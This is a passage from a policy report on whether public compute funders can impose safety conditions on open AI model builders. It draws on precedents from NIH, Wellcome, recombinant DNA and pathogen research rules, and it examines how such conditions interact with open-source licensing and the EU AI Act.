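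A host may also see only a small part of the work. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that the final training of Moshi, an open speech model from the French nonprofit Kyutai, used under 4% of the project's total computing. For BLOOM, an earlier open language model, the paper reports that final training used 31% of the computing done on the same cluster. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs and debugging. If a builder does that work elsewhere, the host of the final run must rely on documents to learn how the team chose its data.

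If the builder publishes its training data, others are more likely to detect a violation, but often only after the model's release. For a safety condition, inspecting the filtered data before the main training run is more useful than a thorough investigation a year later.

### How dependent the builders are

The Swiss project comes close to depending on a single supplier for its computing. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge only one computing grant, from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Coles and colleagues put the main training run of the larger Apertus model at over 6 million GPU hours in about three months. That would cost $12 million at $2 an hour and about $42 million at the Azure price, not counting experiments. The centre's engineers also traced crashes to faults deep in the processors' software and wrote special code for one component of the model. Another host would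 have to supply similar help, or the team would lose time.

On these figures, the Swiss builders would accept almost any safety condition short of a ban on publishing. It is less certain that they would keep it. ETH Zurich runs the centre and helped build the model, so the real value of p depends on whether ETH would punish its own project.

OpenEuroLLM depends on one public supercomputing system but can get time on it in several ways. In May 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) won 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI through a Finnish call. The same month, Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025) announced that EuroHPC had awarded 3 million hours on Leonardo jointly to OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM, a related project to build open multilingual models, for an artificial training set in 40 languages. In December OpenEuroLLM received over 10 million more hours, spread across LUMI, Leonardo,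 Jupiter and MareNostrum 5. "This is the fuel we need," a researcher at one partner told AI Sweden (2025). EuroHPC awarded about 90% of the hours from these three awards, counting the joint award in full.

Individual partners have other sources of compute. The language technology group at the University of Oslo has for years built open models on Norway's national machines, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian Language Technology Scales Up with Access to Europe's Largest Supercomputers* (2025). One result is an experimental chatbot with 11 billion parameters. Martins (2025), in *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*, maps collaborations between EuroLLM's researchers and others involving two French supercomputers and machines in Spain and Italy. These routes are good enough for medium-sized models but would be a poor replacement for 10 million compute hours.

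Europe has enough processors to give a large project a second host. *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), by the European technology policy think tank Interface, reports that Jupiter in Germany has 24,000 Nvidia chips of the type Apertus used and that MareNostrum 5 in Spain has 4,480 similar ones. At full capacity, Jupiter could deliver 6 million GPU hours in about ten and a half days, but it also has to serve climate scientists, physicists and other users. Interface concludes that the AI Factories suit research on medium-sized models but cannot match commercial clouds, where customers can pay to get past a shortage.

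A European university would most likely replace one EuroHPC machine with another, so a condition that EuroHPC applied across its network would be hard to avoid. If only one host centre set the condition, the builder could apply to a centre in another country.

Ai2 has more choice. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that training and developing Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU hours, all on one cluster in Texas hosted by the company Cirrascale. Ai2 used another 4.9 million hours on the slower processors of Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training data. Frontier's operators could have set terms for the data but could not have observed the training directly.

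At $2 an hour, the 8.34 million hours would cost about $16.7 million. The NSF and Nvidia award averages $30 million a year, so those two funders now matter a great deal to Ai2, though it also has foundation money and gifts from Google. Ai2 could probably finance one large model without NSF, but not five years of them, especially if its main foundation has lost interest in general-purpose models.

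A builder who turns down a grant can instead adapt an existing open model, which is much cheaper. Researchers in one EuroHPC project plan to train a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate larger open ones. EuroHPC JU lists their request as about 360,000 GPU hours, or $720,000 at the same price. Further training of an existing model can cost even less. Morrison and colleagues report that the last stages of training that turned Ai2's 32-billion-parameter base model into one that reasons at length took about 97,000 GPU hours, which comes to less than $200,000. A builder who is content with an adapted model has little need for a large compute grant, but one who wants a fully open model can start only from the few models whose makers published their data.

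### If builders choose the most lenient funder

A strict funder could drive builders to a lax one and have no influence over their models. This objection is sound for small projects. A team that needs 50,000 GPU hours can find them in several places or rent them for about $100,000, and donors such as Google ask for very little in return. If one programme required weeks of safety work for an award of that size, sensible applicants would go elsewhere.

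Few funders offer large awards, so a team with a 10-million-hour award from EuroHPC would not give it up to avoid tests that use 2.5% of the hours. It might give it up to avoid a ban on publishing, so funders would most need to agree with one another on that condition. A reasonable policy would start with large awards and exempt most small projects, except those in hazardous fields such as virus research.

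The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge gives some evidence that a big enough award attracts builders despite its terms. The challenge offered one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). *Sovereign Compute*, a commentary on the result, reports that entrants had to promise to comply with the AI Act, follow open science principles and give the public broad access to the model. The EUROPA consortium accepted these terms. The promise to comply with the AI Act probably added little to its obligations, since the Act would apply anyway.

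The same commentary describes one builder that could have refused such conditions, the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it arranged $830 million in debt financing for a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia processors, and its private lenders impose no comparable duties of openness or safety reporting. No noncommercial builder has that much money, but building a model without public support may be getting cheaper. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, estimate that Motif, a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people, spent about $15 million on computing, including experiments, to train a model that beat the best American open models on one index. A wealthy foundation could pay that much for a university to do the same without consulting any public programme.

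### If contributors continue outside the project

Even if the institution complies, people who worked on the model can take their knowledge elsewhere. In a fully open project they can take nearly everything, because the team publishes its code, data and intermediate versions as it goes. Ai2 presents the reuse of such material as an advantage of its work, but the material would also help a former contributor finish a model that the funder had stopped.

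The remaining work can be cheap. Final training runs took about 1.5 million of the 8.34 million processor hours that Morrison and colleagues counted, so a group that had the results of the experiments could repeat those runs for around $3 million at $2 an hour. Continuing from a finished base model costs far less. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 trained its best reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 processors, according to *Olmo 3*. At the same rate, that is about $226,000, which a company or a rich individual could easily provide.

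A funder can address this by setting conditions that apply early in the project. If the builder filters the data before the main training run, every intermediate version lacks the hazardous knowledge, and anyone who continues the work would have to add it. A test done only before the final release comes too late for versions already online. The agreement should therefore cover all weights the project publishes, including intermediate ones, and the builder should test early versions before posting them.

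Contributors who leave also give up the institution's name, its engineers and its future awards, and some will accept that. But once the project has published a version of the model, strangers can continue developing it as easily as former members can, so a clause that binds contributors personally would add little protection. It would also make people reluctant to join. The funder would do better to decide what the project may publish and when.

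### If the state is funding its own national model

A government that has praised a national model in public may not want to punish its builders. When the European Commission announced that EUROPA had won, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the model would show "that we can match the best". The Commission chose only one winner, and *Sovereign Compute* points out that it has no fallback if EUROPA fails. Cutting off EUROPA's computing time would end the Commission's own project, so a builder could reasonably doubt a threat to do so.

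South Korea shows that a state can nevertheless enforce its conditions. In 2025 its government chose five teams to develop independent national models. It reviews them about every six months and moves resources from the teams it eliminates to those that remain. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, along with NC AI, which had come last. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that every team had to train its model from scratch, but Naver had used ready-made components for processing video and audio without resetting their weights. Ten outside specialists had read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete for the vacant place.

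The two sides' supporters disagree about how clear the rule was. Kan and colleagues write that the government did not specify which open-source components were allowed until after the teams had submitted their models. A science ministry official told Asia Business Daily that the ministry's guidelines contained relevant wording and examples, and that, as far as the official knew, Naver had not asked beforehand. A funder could avoid such a dispute over a safety condition by naming the tests in the agreement and answering builders' questions in writing.

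The penalty did not last long. In September, less than eight months after Naver's elimination, the same ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports. The ministry will provide up to 256 processors for ten months. Naver is adding 4,000 of its own and its partner LG another 256, so the state supplies less than 6% of the total. Naver therefore had little to fear from losing public computing time.

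The Korean case is therefore only partly reassuring. The ministry enforced a rule about originality, not safety, against a company that could withstand losing, and other teams remained in the competition. Removing the Swiss project from Alps would leave Switzerland without its national model. A government in that position is more likely to impose a small penalty, such as withholding the last tenth of the award until the builder completes a missing test, than a large one. Before training begins, it could also give outside reviewers the power to decide on sanctions, so that ministers would have to overrule them publicly to spare the project.

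## How funding conditions have worked in other research

A funder who held back the last tenth of an award until the builder ran a missing test would have a precedent. In 2012 the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, began withholding final payments from researchers who had not made their papers free to read. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, soon adopted a similar penalty. For fifty years, NIH has also used its grants to control genetic engineering, and the US government has refused to fund some experiments on dangerous viruses. At Stanford University, some AI researchers had to complete an ethics review before receiving their grants. Among these examples, only the publication rules have compliance rates from before and after a penalty.

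### Withholding money over unpublished papers

NIH at first only asked the researchers it funded to deposit their papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive, and few did. Albanese, in *Is the NIH Mandate Working?*, put compliance at 4%, while Poynder (2012) concluded from NIH documents that it was 19%. In December 2007 Congress made deposit compulsory, with a limit of 12 months after publication, and Albanese reported that compliance then approached 60%.

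Poynder noted that the rate seemed to be levelling off by 2012. NIH then announced that it would delay a grant if any paper from the research was missing from the archive, according to Grant's *NIH To Enforce OA Policy*. NIH started doing so in July 2013.

Since 2006, Wellcome had required free access to papers from research it funded. In March 2012, its head of digital services called a compliance rate of 55% "simply not acceptable" (Price, 2012, *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough on Open Access*). Three months later, the charity announced that it could withhold the final payment of a grant and disregard papers in breach when their authors applied for more money (Price, 2012, *Wellcome Trust Strengthens its Open Access Policy*). The withheld payment could reach 10% of the grant's value, according to *Wellcome Open Access policy and non-compliance* (2015), a notice from the library of LSHTM, a London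 medical school.

Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open access policy* (2014), which summarises a report in *Nature*, gives the results up to April 2014. Wellcome had withheld 63 payments in a year. NIH had also delayed grants but did not count them.

| Funder | Voluntary | Compulsory, before money was withheld | After the funder began withholding money |
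|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 4% or 19% | Nearly 60%, later 75% | 82% |
| Wellcome | No figure | 55% | 69% |

At NIH, most of the improvement came from making compliance compulsory, before the agency delayed any grants. After both funders began withholding money, the share of papers in breach fell by about three-tenths at each, from 25% to 18% at NIH and from 45% to 31% at Wellcome. Neither comparison had a control group, and NIH was also working with universities and publishers to raise compliance. But NIH's compliance rate had been levelling off, which makes it less likely that the later rise would have happened anyway.

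This is the best available evidence that a funder can change what researchers do after they have finished the research. Depositing a paper takes little work and a funder can discover a breach by searching the archive, yet nearly a third of Wellcome's papers were still in breach two years after the charity announced its crackdown. The evidence is most relevant to a duty to run tests and report the results, which is also fairly easy to fulfil. Withholding a model's weights would be a far greater sacrifice for a builder than uploading a manuscript is for an author, so the same penalty would be less effective.

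Large model projects might still comply more often than these rates suggest. A researcher who is one of a funder's thousands of grant holders can easily forget to deposit a paper, but releasing a 70-billion-parameter model is a single decision that many people at the institution will know about. A funder with five such projects can also call each team.

NIH has since removed the 12-month delay it used to allow. According to UW–Madison's *Update from UW Libraries on NIH and public access to publications*, manuscripts accepted since 1 July 2025 must be free to read on the day of publication. A funder can therefore start with a lenient condition and tighten it once recipients are used to it, though NIH took more than five years just to go from making the rule compulsory to delaying the first grants.

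### Reaching work the funder did not pay for

NIH's publication rule covers only papers from research NIH supports, much as a compute grant's conditions cover only the funded project. NIH's rules on genetic engineering are broader because they apply to the whole institution.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The technique, called recombinant DNA, lets bacteria make useful products such as insulin, but some scientists feared it could also make a harmless bacterium infectious. They postponed certain experiments, and about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. NIH turned these into guidelines in June 1976.

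The first version of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research applied only to research that NIH supported, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). Other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines for research they funded. Later versions covered even privately funded projects if they took place at an organisation with any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, as NIH (2002) reminded researchers.

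The current NIH guidelines, from April 2024, make compliance a condition of funding. If a privately funded project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for all recombinant DNA research at that institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH's approval before starting any such project. Researchers could therefore lose their grants because a colleague in another department broke the rules on a company-funded project, so the university has a reason to supervise all of this research, whoever funds it.

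Universities do this through local biosafety committees, which approve the risk assessment and the precautions for many experiments. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that in 1976 the scientists preferred decisions by a central NIH office because they did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments. He also recalls that central approval of every change to a running project caused delays and irritated researchers. The revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 began to return responsibility to the institutions. A year later, many researchers using a common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* had to notify only their local committee. Johnson reported that about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain.

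The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could cover all recombinant DNA research in the country. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills over two years, but scientists campaigned against them and none reached the floor of either house. Most companies decided to follow the guidelines anyway. Johnson does not explain why, though the bills and several local ordinances would have given companies a reason to look responsible.

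The government could also offer incentives other than grants. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, an official paper, acknowledges that no statute allowed the government to impose the guidelines on private institutions that received no federal funding. It could, however, process a company's patent application faster if the company certified that it complied, wholly or in part. A compute funder could similarly offer developers it does not fund a useful service, such as free safety testing or model hosting, in return for following its rules.

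Neither Johnson nor Fredrickson gives a compliance rate. By 1982 many scientists thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated, so the absence of a disaster would not show that the guidelines prevented one. The episode is better evidence of how far a funding condition can reach than of how much harm it can prevent.

If the courts allow such a broad grant term, a compute programme could copy the institutional rule by requiring any university that accepts its GPU hours to test every large model the university publishes, including those trained on computers the programme did not supply. The rule would suit a university such as ETH Zurich better than a consortium like OpenEuroLLM, whose company partners have their own products. It would also not cover volunteer groups, which have no institution to which the rule could apply.

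The larger weakness is that funding conditions would not reach much of the field. In 1976, NIH supported most of the affected research and industry did little of it, whereas companies publish most of the strongest open models.

NIH now proposes to extend its guidelines to laboratory research with biohazards of any kind. Under the draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026), any NIH funding would bind the institution, whereas at present only support for recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA work does. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), an authorised official would sign an assurance, valid for four years, that the institution will comply. The institution would also have to post its incident reports on a public website. NIH set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for comments.

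The four-year assurance would suit compute grants, which often last six or twelve months. A university could agree on its testing procedures with EuroHPC or NAIRR once, and each team would then need to describe only what was unusual about its model.

### Refusing money for dangerous pathogen research

NIH's guidelines let most genetic engineering go ahead with precautions. But from October 2014 to December 2017, the US government withheld new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more transmissible. It used the time to design a review process. It also asked researchers with other funding to pause, but could not compel them.

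The government issued a broader oversight policy in May 2024, and agencies were due to apply it from May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy. NIH immediately announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. It would suspend funding for such research everywhere else. All NIH award holders also had to review their own projects.

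The replacement took much longer. The order allowed 120 days, which ran out in early September 2025. Later that month, Reason (2025) found indications that NIH was still funding risky virus research. On 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, the United States Government (2026) issued the policy now in force. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had flagged stayed on hold until the agency wrote its own guidance, for which it had another 120 days.

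A funder can stop payments within days but may take more than a year to decide exactly what it objects to. During a similar pause, a model builder would lose its place in the queue for a supercomputer, and its staff might leave. A compute programme would do better to have its definitions and reviewers ready before it announces a restriction.

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research aims for, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application. A single independent body reviews doubtful cases, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency. Each year, it may also audit up to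 a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no concern.

Similar audits would make compute applicants' risk assessments more trustworthy, because an applicant who knows that someone may check one statement in four has less to gain from a careless or false answer. The independent body could also be a model for an outside check on the Swiss project. But a 90-day review added to NAIRR's three months would double the wait for an award, so a compute programme should send only a few large or hazardous projects for such a review.

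The penalties are much harsher than any in the published compute terms. An agency can revoke current funding and bar the researcher or the institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. It can also treat a researcher's breach as a breach by the employer. Award terms should also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That phrase comes from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue those who obtain its money dishonestly.

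The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to apply the ban to privately funded work. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must report such work each year, whoever pays for it. Other institutions are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight and warned that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. The 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding by 1 November 2025. Officials missed that deadline, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*.

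Scientists disagree about the ban. The administration says it still allows work on essential medicines and defences against biological weapons, but infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy has no enforcement record yet to settle the disagreement, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

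### Whether the pathogen policy covers AI models

The ban mostly does not cover AI models trained on biological data. Purely computational research is not prohibited, even if it uses software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with prohibiting funding for such work.

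An American university could therefore use federal money to train a protein model like the ones Maiwald and colleagues withheld, and publish it without breaking the ban. The lead researcher would probably still have to check the project against the policy's definitions, because the policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. Institutions must also avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security. An agency could try to apply that duty to a model's weights, but the text does not mention weights, and a builder could reasonably read the duty as being about papers and data.

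The ban suits experiments better than models because the physical work comes after the design. If a researcher designs a more dangerous virus on a computer, the government can still refuse to fund the laboratory that would make it. This protection fails if someone downloads the published model and uses a private laboratory, because that person never applies for a federal grant. A condition on the model's builder may then be the only one that a public funder can impose.

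### Ethics review before Stanford's AI grants

*ESR* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes how one of Stanford's AI funding programmes withheld grants until researchers had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Applicants wrote a statement describing how their project might harm society and how they would reduce those harms. After the programme had chosen proposals on scientific merit, a panel drawn from across the university read the statements, commented on them and could ask for further changes before the programme released the money.

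The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns were whether the research could harm minority groups, who had a say in the research plan, whether the data represented the people it was meant to represent, and whether others could use the research to do harm (dual use). Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the researchers afterwards. Of those who responded, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

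The 58% is weak evidence of safer research. It is a share of the respondents, not of the 41 proposals, and it relies on self-reports. Respondents may have wanted to please colleagues who had just approved their grants, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new dataset to an extra paragraph. The survey also had no comparison group of researchers who received money without a review. The respondents' unanimous willingness to return is more useful, because it suggests that the burden was light enough for researchers to accept. It may also mean that the panel seldom asked them to do anything they did not want to do.

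NSF, its British counterpart and the European Commission have long asked applicants to describe a project's wider impact. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that their wording emphasises public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm. At Stanford the panel read the statement only after the scientific selection, so applicants who were frank about a danger were not at a disadvantage against rivals who left it out. NAIRR could usefully copy this order by asking for a risk assessment only from the projects its reviewers had already recommended.

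Later evidence on whether ethics review changes AI research comes mostly from conferences, which review finished papers. In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023, another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered single rounds of review or ethical practice in general, not whether the reviews shaped the research, so it follows flagged papers from one submission to the next. Comparing what researchers wrote before and after a review gives stronger evidence than asking them whether they changed anything.

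A funder of AI models could go further than Stanford's review did, because it could check the finished model against the plan. If its panel asked the builder to filter a hazardous subject out of the training data, the builder's removal figures and the model's test scores would show whether the builder had done so. Stanford's review included no such measurements, and its panel made its recommendation before the research began.

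### Hazard levels, inspection and release

A university biosafety committee can look up a disease agent on an agreed risk scale, but a compute funder has no equivalent list for models. NIH sorts agents into four risk groups, from those that do not make healthy adults ill to those likely to cause serious or fatal disease for which there is usually no treatment. Four levels of laboratory precautions go with these groups, and the committee may raise or lower the level for a particular experiment.

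NIH did not start with a settled scale of risk either. Fredrickson recalls that its committee "succeeded in scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure", and the current guidelines still call risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". The first version of the guidelines needed revising within six months, but it had no procedure for revision, so the rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science moved on. Fredrickson also regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted it had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic.

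AI funders could therefore adopt provisional hazard levels without waiting for a perfect test, provided they set a date for revising them and involve both people who know the hazard and people who know the models. Six months would be a sensible interval because companies release stronger open models so quickly.

Inspection is harder to apply to open AI models. A committee can inspect a laboratory's doors, safety cabinets and freezer for as long as the work continues, but it would learn little about a model by looking at the machines in a supercomputing centre. The laboratory's duty to contain a virus also has no equivalent for open models, because developers train them to be released.

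| Precedent | Reach beyond the funded project | Sanction | Measured result | Can a breach be put right afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH and Wellcome publication rules | None; papers from funded research only | Delayed grants; up to 10% withheld | Compliance up from 75% to 82% and from 55% to 69% | Yes, by depositing the paper late |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | All such work at a funded institution | Loss of NIH support across the institution | No compliance rate; most companies followed voluntarily | Often, unless an organism has escaped |
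| US pathogen policy, 2026 | Institutions report work that others fund | Loss of funding; up to five years' exclusion | None yet | Sometimes, by halting the work |
| Stanford ethics review | None | No grant until the review is complete | 58% of respondents reported an influence | Review comes before the work |

The publication rules have the best numbers, but they work largely because a late paper is still useful. When NIH delays a grant over a missing paper, the author deposits it, the public can read it and NIH releases the money. Wellcome withheld 63 payments, and each could still have led to a free paper. If those grant holders had released untested models instead, the same penalty might have produced test reports only after other people had copied the weights. A funder that applies this penalty to models should require the test report before release and treat a release without one as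 a breach, even if the report arrives a week later.

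## What safety conditions would cost openness

Requiring a builder to submit a test report before release delays publication by a few weeks but doesn't make the model less open. Under other safety conditions, the model may no longer count as open source, other groups may reuse and reproduce it less, and outside safety researchers may lose access to the weights or data they work with. Nearly every condition also causes some delay and takes staff time. Anyone can check whether a model is open source by reading its licence. The other losses are harder to establish, because nobody seems to have published the same model under two sets of terms and measured how people used each.

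### Why a restrictive licence is not open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American nonprofit, maintains the definitions of open source that most developers use. Its older definition, for software, bars licences from excluding any field of activity, such as business or genetic research. In October 2024 OSI added a definition for AI. According to The Digital Insider's *Industry leaders back open-source AI definition*, its four freedoms let anyone use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", study it, modify it and share it. Users must also get the parameters, the complete source code and detailed information about the data.

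A licence that forbids certain uses violates the definition's first freedom, to use the model without asking permission, however good the reason for the ban. If a licence prohibited work on making viruses more transmissible, a vaccine laboratory might have to ask the builder whether its experiment counted. Vetted access fails for the same reason. Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data is compatible with the definition, which concerns only the data that went into the model.

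OSI complains in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that companies call systems open source although their licences restrict these freedoms. The Software Freedom Conservancy, another nonprofit, points out that OSI never secured a trademark on "open source", so it cannot stop Meta from using the term for Llama. Failing OSI's test therefore matters to a builder mainly when a contract or a law relies on the term, as the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge and the AI Act both do.

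The Open Source Initiative (OSI) cites one estimate that open source contributed €65 billion to €95 billion to the European economy and another that puts the demand-side value of widely used open-source software at $8.8 trillion. Both figures are for software, and neither shows how much of that value would remain if licences banned a few uses. OSI's more useful argument here is that the value comes from a small, stable set of licences that people already understand. A company that knows the Apache licence needs no lawyer to use another Apache model, but if every funder wrote its own list of banned uses, a developer who combined models from three funders would have to follow three lists.

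Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* calls OSI's position conservative, because developers already share a substantial proportion of open models under licences with use restrictions, and such licences may still offer meaningful openness. That is largely right for someone who just wants to download and adapt a model.

### BLOOM and the licences that followed

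The best-known publicly supported model with such a licence is BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages. BigScience, a temporary collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay and published the weights in July 2022. The model-sharing company Hugging Face coordinated the collaboration. In its 2024 response to a US government inquiry, Hugging Face names BLOOM as one of two open counterparts to OpenAI's closed GPT-3.

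BigScience wrote its own Responsible AI License, or RAIL, so BLOOM is evidence of how such a term works and says little about how builders react when a funder demands one. The licence allowed commercial use, modification and redistribution, but prohibited 13 kinds of use. Users could not, for example:

- break the law or harm minors
- spread false information in order to hurt someone
- publish the model's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it
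- give medical advice or interpret medical results
- predict whether a person will commit a crime

Anyone who shared the model or a modified version had to impose the same bans on the next user. The list of bans did not name biological weapons or military use, though the ban on unlawful use would cover most private weapons work.

Besides failing OSI's definition, BLOOM's licence had broad restrictions. A hospital would have breached it by using BLOOM to help interpret blood tests, even if a doctor checked every result. The licence's legal basis was also uncertain, because open licences normally rely on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers calculated by a computer. Open Future reports that OSI avoided setting a standard for sharing weights because of this uncertainty.

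BigScience is not publicly known to have taken any user to court. Users may have obeyed the terms, but a breach would also have been hard to find, and BigScience was a temporary project with no permanent legal staff to pursue anyone.

Similar licences still spread quickly. The image generator Stable Diffusion adopted one in August 2022, and the programming model StarCoder followed in 2023. Stable Diffusion's licence also banned harming minors. But *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter from a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), notes that people create sexual images of children with fairly small open-weights models, and gives a later Stable Diffusion release as an example of a model that size.

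Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the Swiss model Apertus under Apache 2.0 and put their restrictions in a separate acceptable use policy for people who download it from Hugging Face. Under the policy, users accept legal responsibility for any personal data they process and agree to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL against claims arising from their use. The policy also advises them to install, every six months, an updated filter that removes personal data people have asked the developers to delete.

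Participants in OSI's online forum suggested that the indemnity might be a restriction that the Apache licence does not contain. They also suggested that the policy may not bind anyone beyond the first download, because a person who gets the unmodified model from another user under Apache 2.0 has to follow only that licence. A funder that wants to ban some uses would face the same problem. Bans that pass to every later user, as BLOOM's did, mean the model is not open source, but a user can avoid any other ban by getting a copy from someone else.

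### What the EU's open-source exemption is worth

In the EU, a restrictive licence can also add to a builder's legal duties by removing an exemption for open models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models usually apply to models that generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴, well above this threshold. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained fall below it and generate no language, so a funder could restrict them without affecting any exemption.

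According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a builder that releases a model as open source does not have to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, prepare separate documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk get none of these exemptions, so EUROPA's builders may have no exemption to lose.

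To qualify, the builder must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and cannot charge for access. The licence must let people freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced by PPC Land (2025), give the details.

| Term of the licence or release | Effect on the exemption |
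|---|---|
| Users must credit the builder or share modified versions on the same terms | Builder keeps it |
| Builder verifies users' identity for safety, without unfair discrimination | Builder keeps it, if anyone interested can still get the model |
| Narrow ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Builder probably keeps it |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Builder loses it |
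| No redistribution | Builder loses it |
| Separate commercial licence, or extra terms above a certain number of users | Builder loses it |

The narrow ban is the doubtful case because the guidelines can be read either way. One paragraph says a licence should restrict use only by requiring attribution and sharing under the same terms. A later one lets builders add safety terms that are proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* highlights the first paragraph and the permission to verify users. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A builder whose licence banned only work on biological weapons would have a good argument for the exemption, but could not be certain of qualifying.

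BLOOM's licence would be harder to defend. Training the model took about 4 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb, so it probably counts as a general-purpose model, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The licence's ban on discriminatory uses fits the Commission's concern for fundamental rights, but its ban on all medical advice looks disproportionate because it would cover much harmless use. A funder that copied BLOOM's list of bans into an award could therefore make the builder lose its exemption in exchange for restrictions that are hard to enforce.

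Even identity checks can put the exemption at risk, because the guidelines treat collecting personal data in exchange for access as payment unless the builder uses the data solely for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A funder could ask for a register of downloaders, but could not use it to promote its other services. It would also risk the exemption by excluding people merely because of the country they come from.

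If a funder allowed only approved researchers to download a Swiss 70-billion-parameter model, the builders would have to write both sets of documentation, keep them up to date and appoint a representative in the EU. In a consortium, these duties usually fall on the coordinator, which might be a single university. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a consortium that had planned to release its model to everyone would have trouble claiming this exclusion.

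For a fully open builder, the extra work is probably modest. Most of what the authorities would ask for, such as the training process, the test results and the compute used, is already in a technical report like the one for Apertus. Keeping the documents current after the grant ends and the team disperses is the greater burden, so a funder that creates this work should also pay for it.

The EU itself suggested that winners of its Large AI Grand Challenge could limit their models to non-commercial use, but a licence with that limit would forfeit the exemption.

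### Changes to the AI Act in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none of which concerns the exemption for open models. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) still described the exemption as available under certain conditions.

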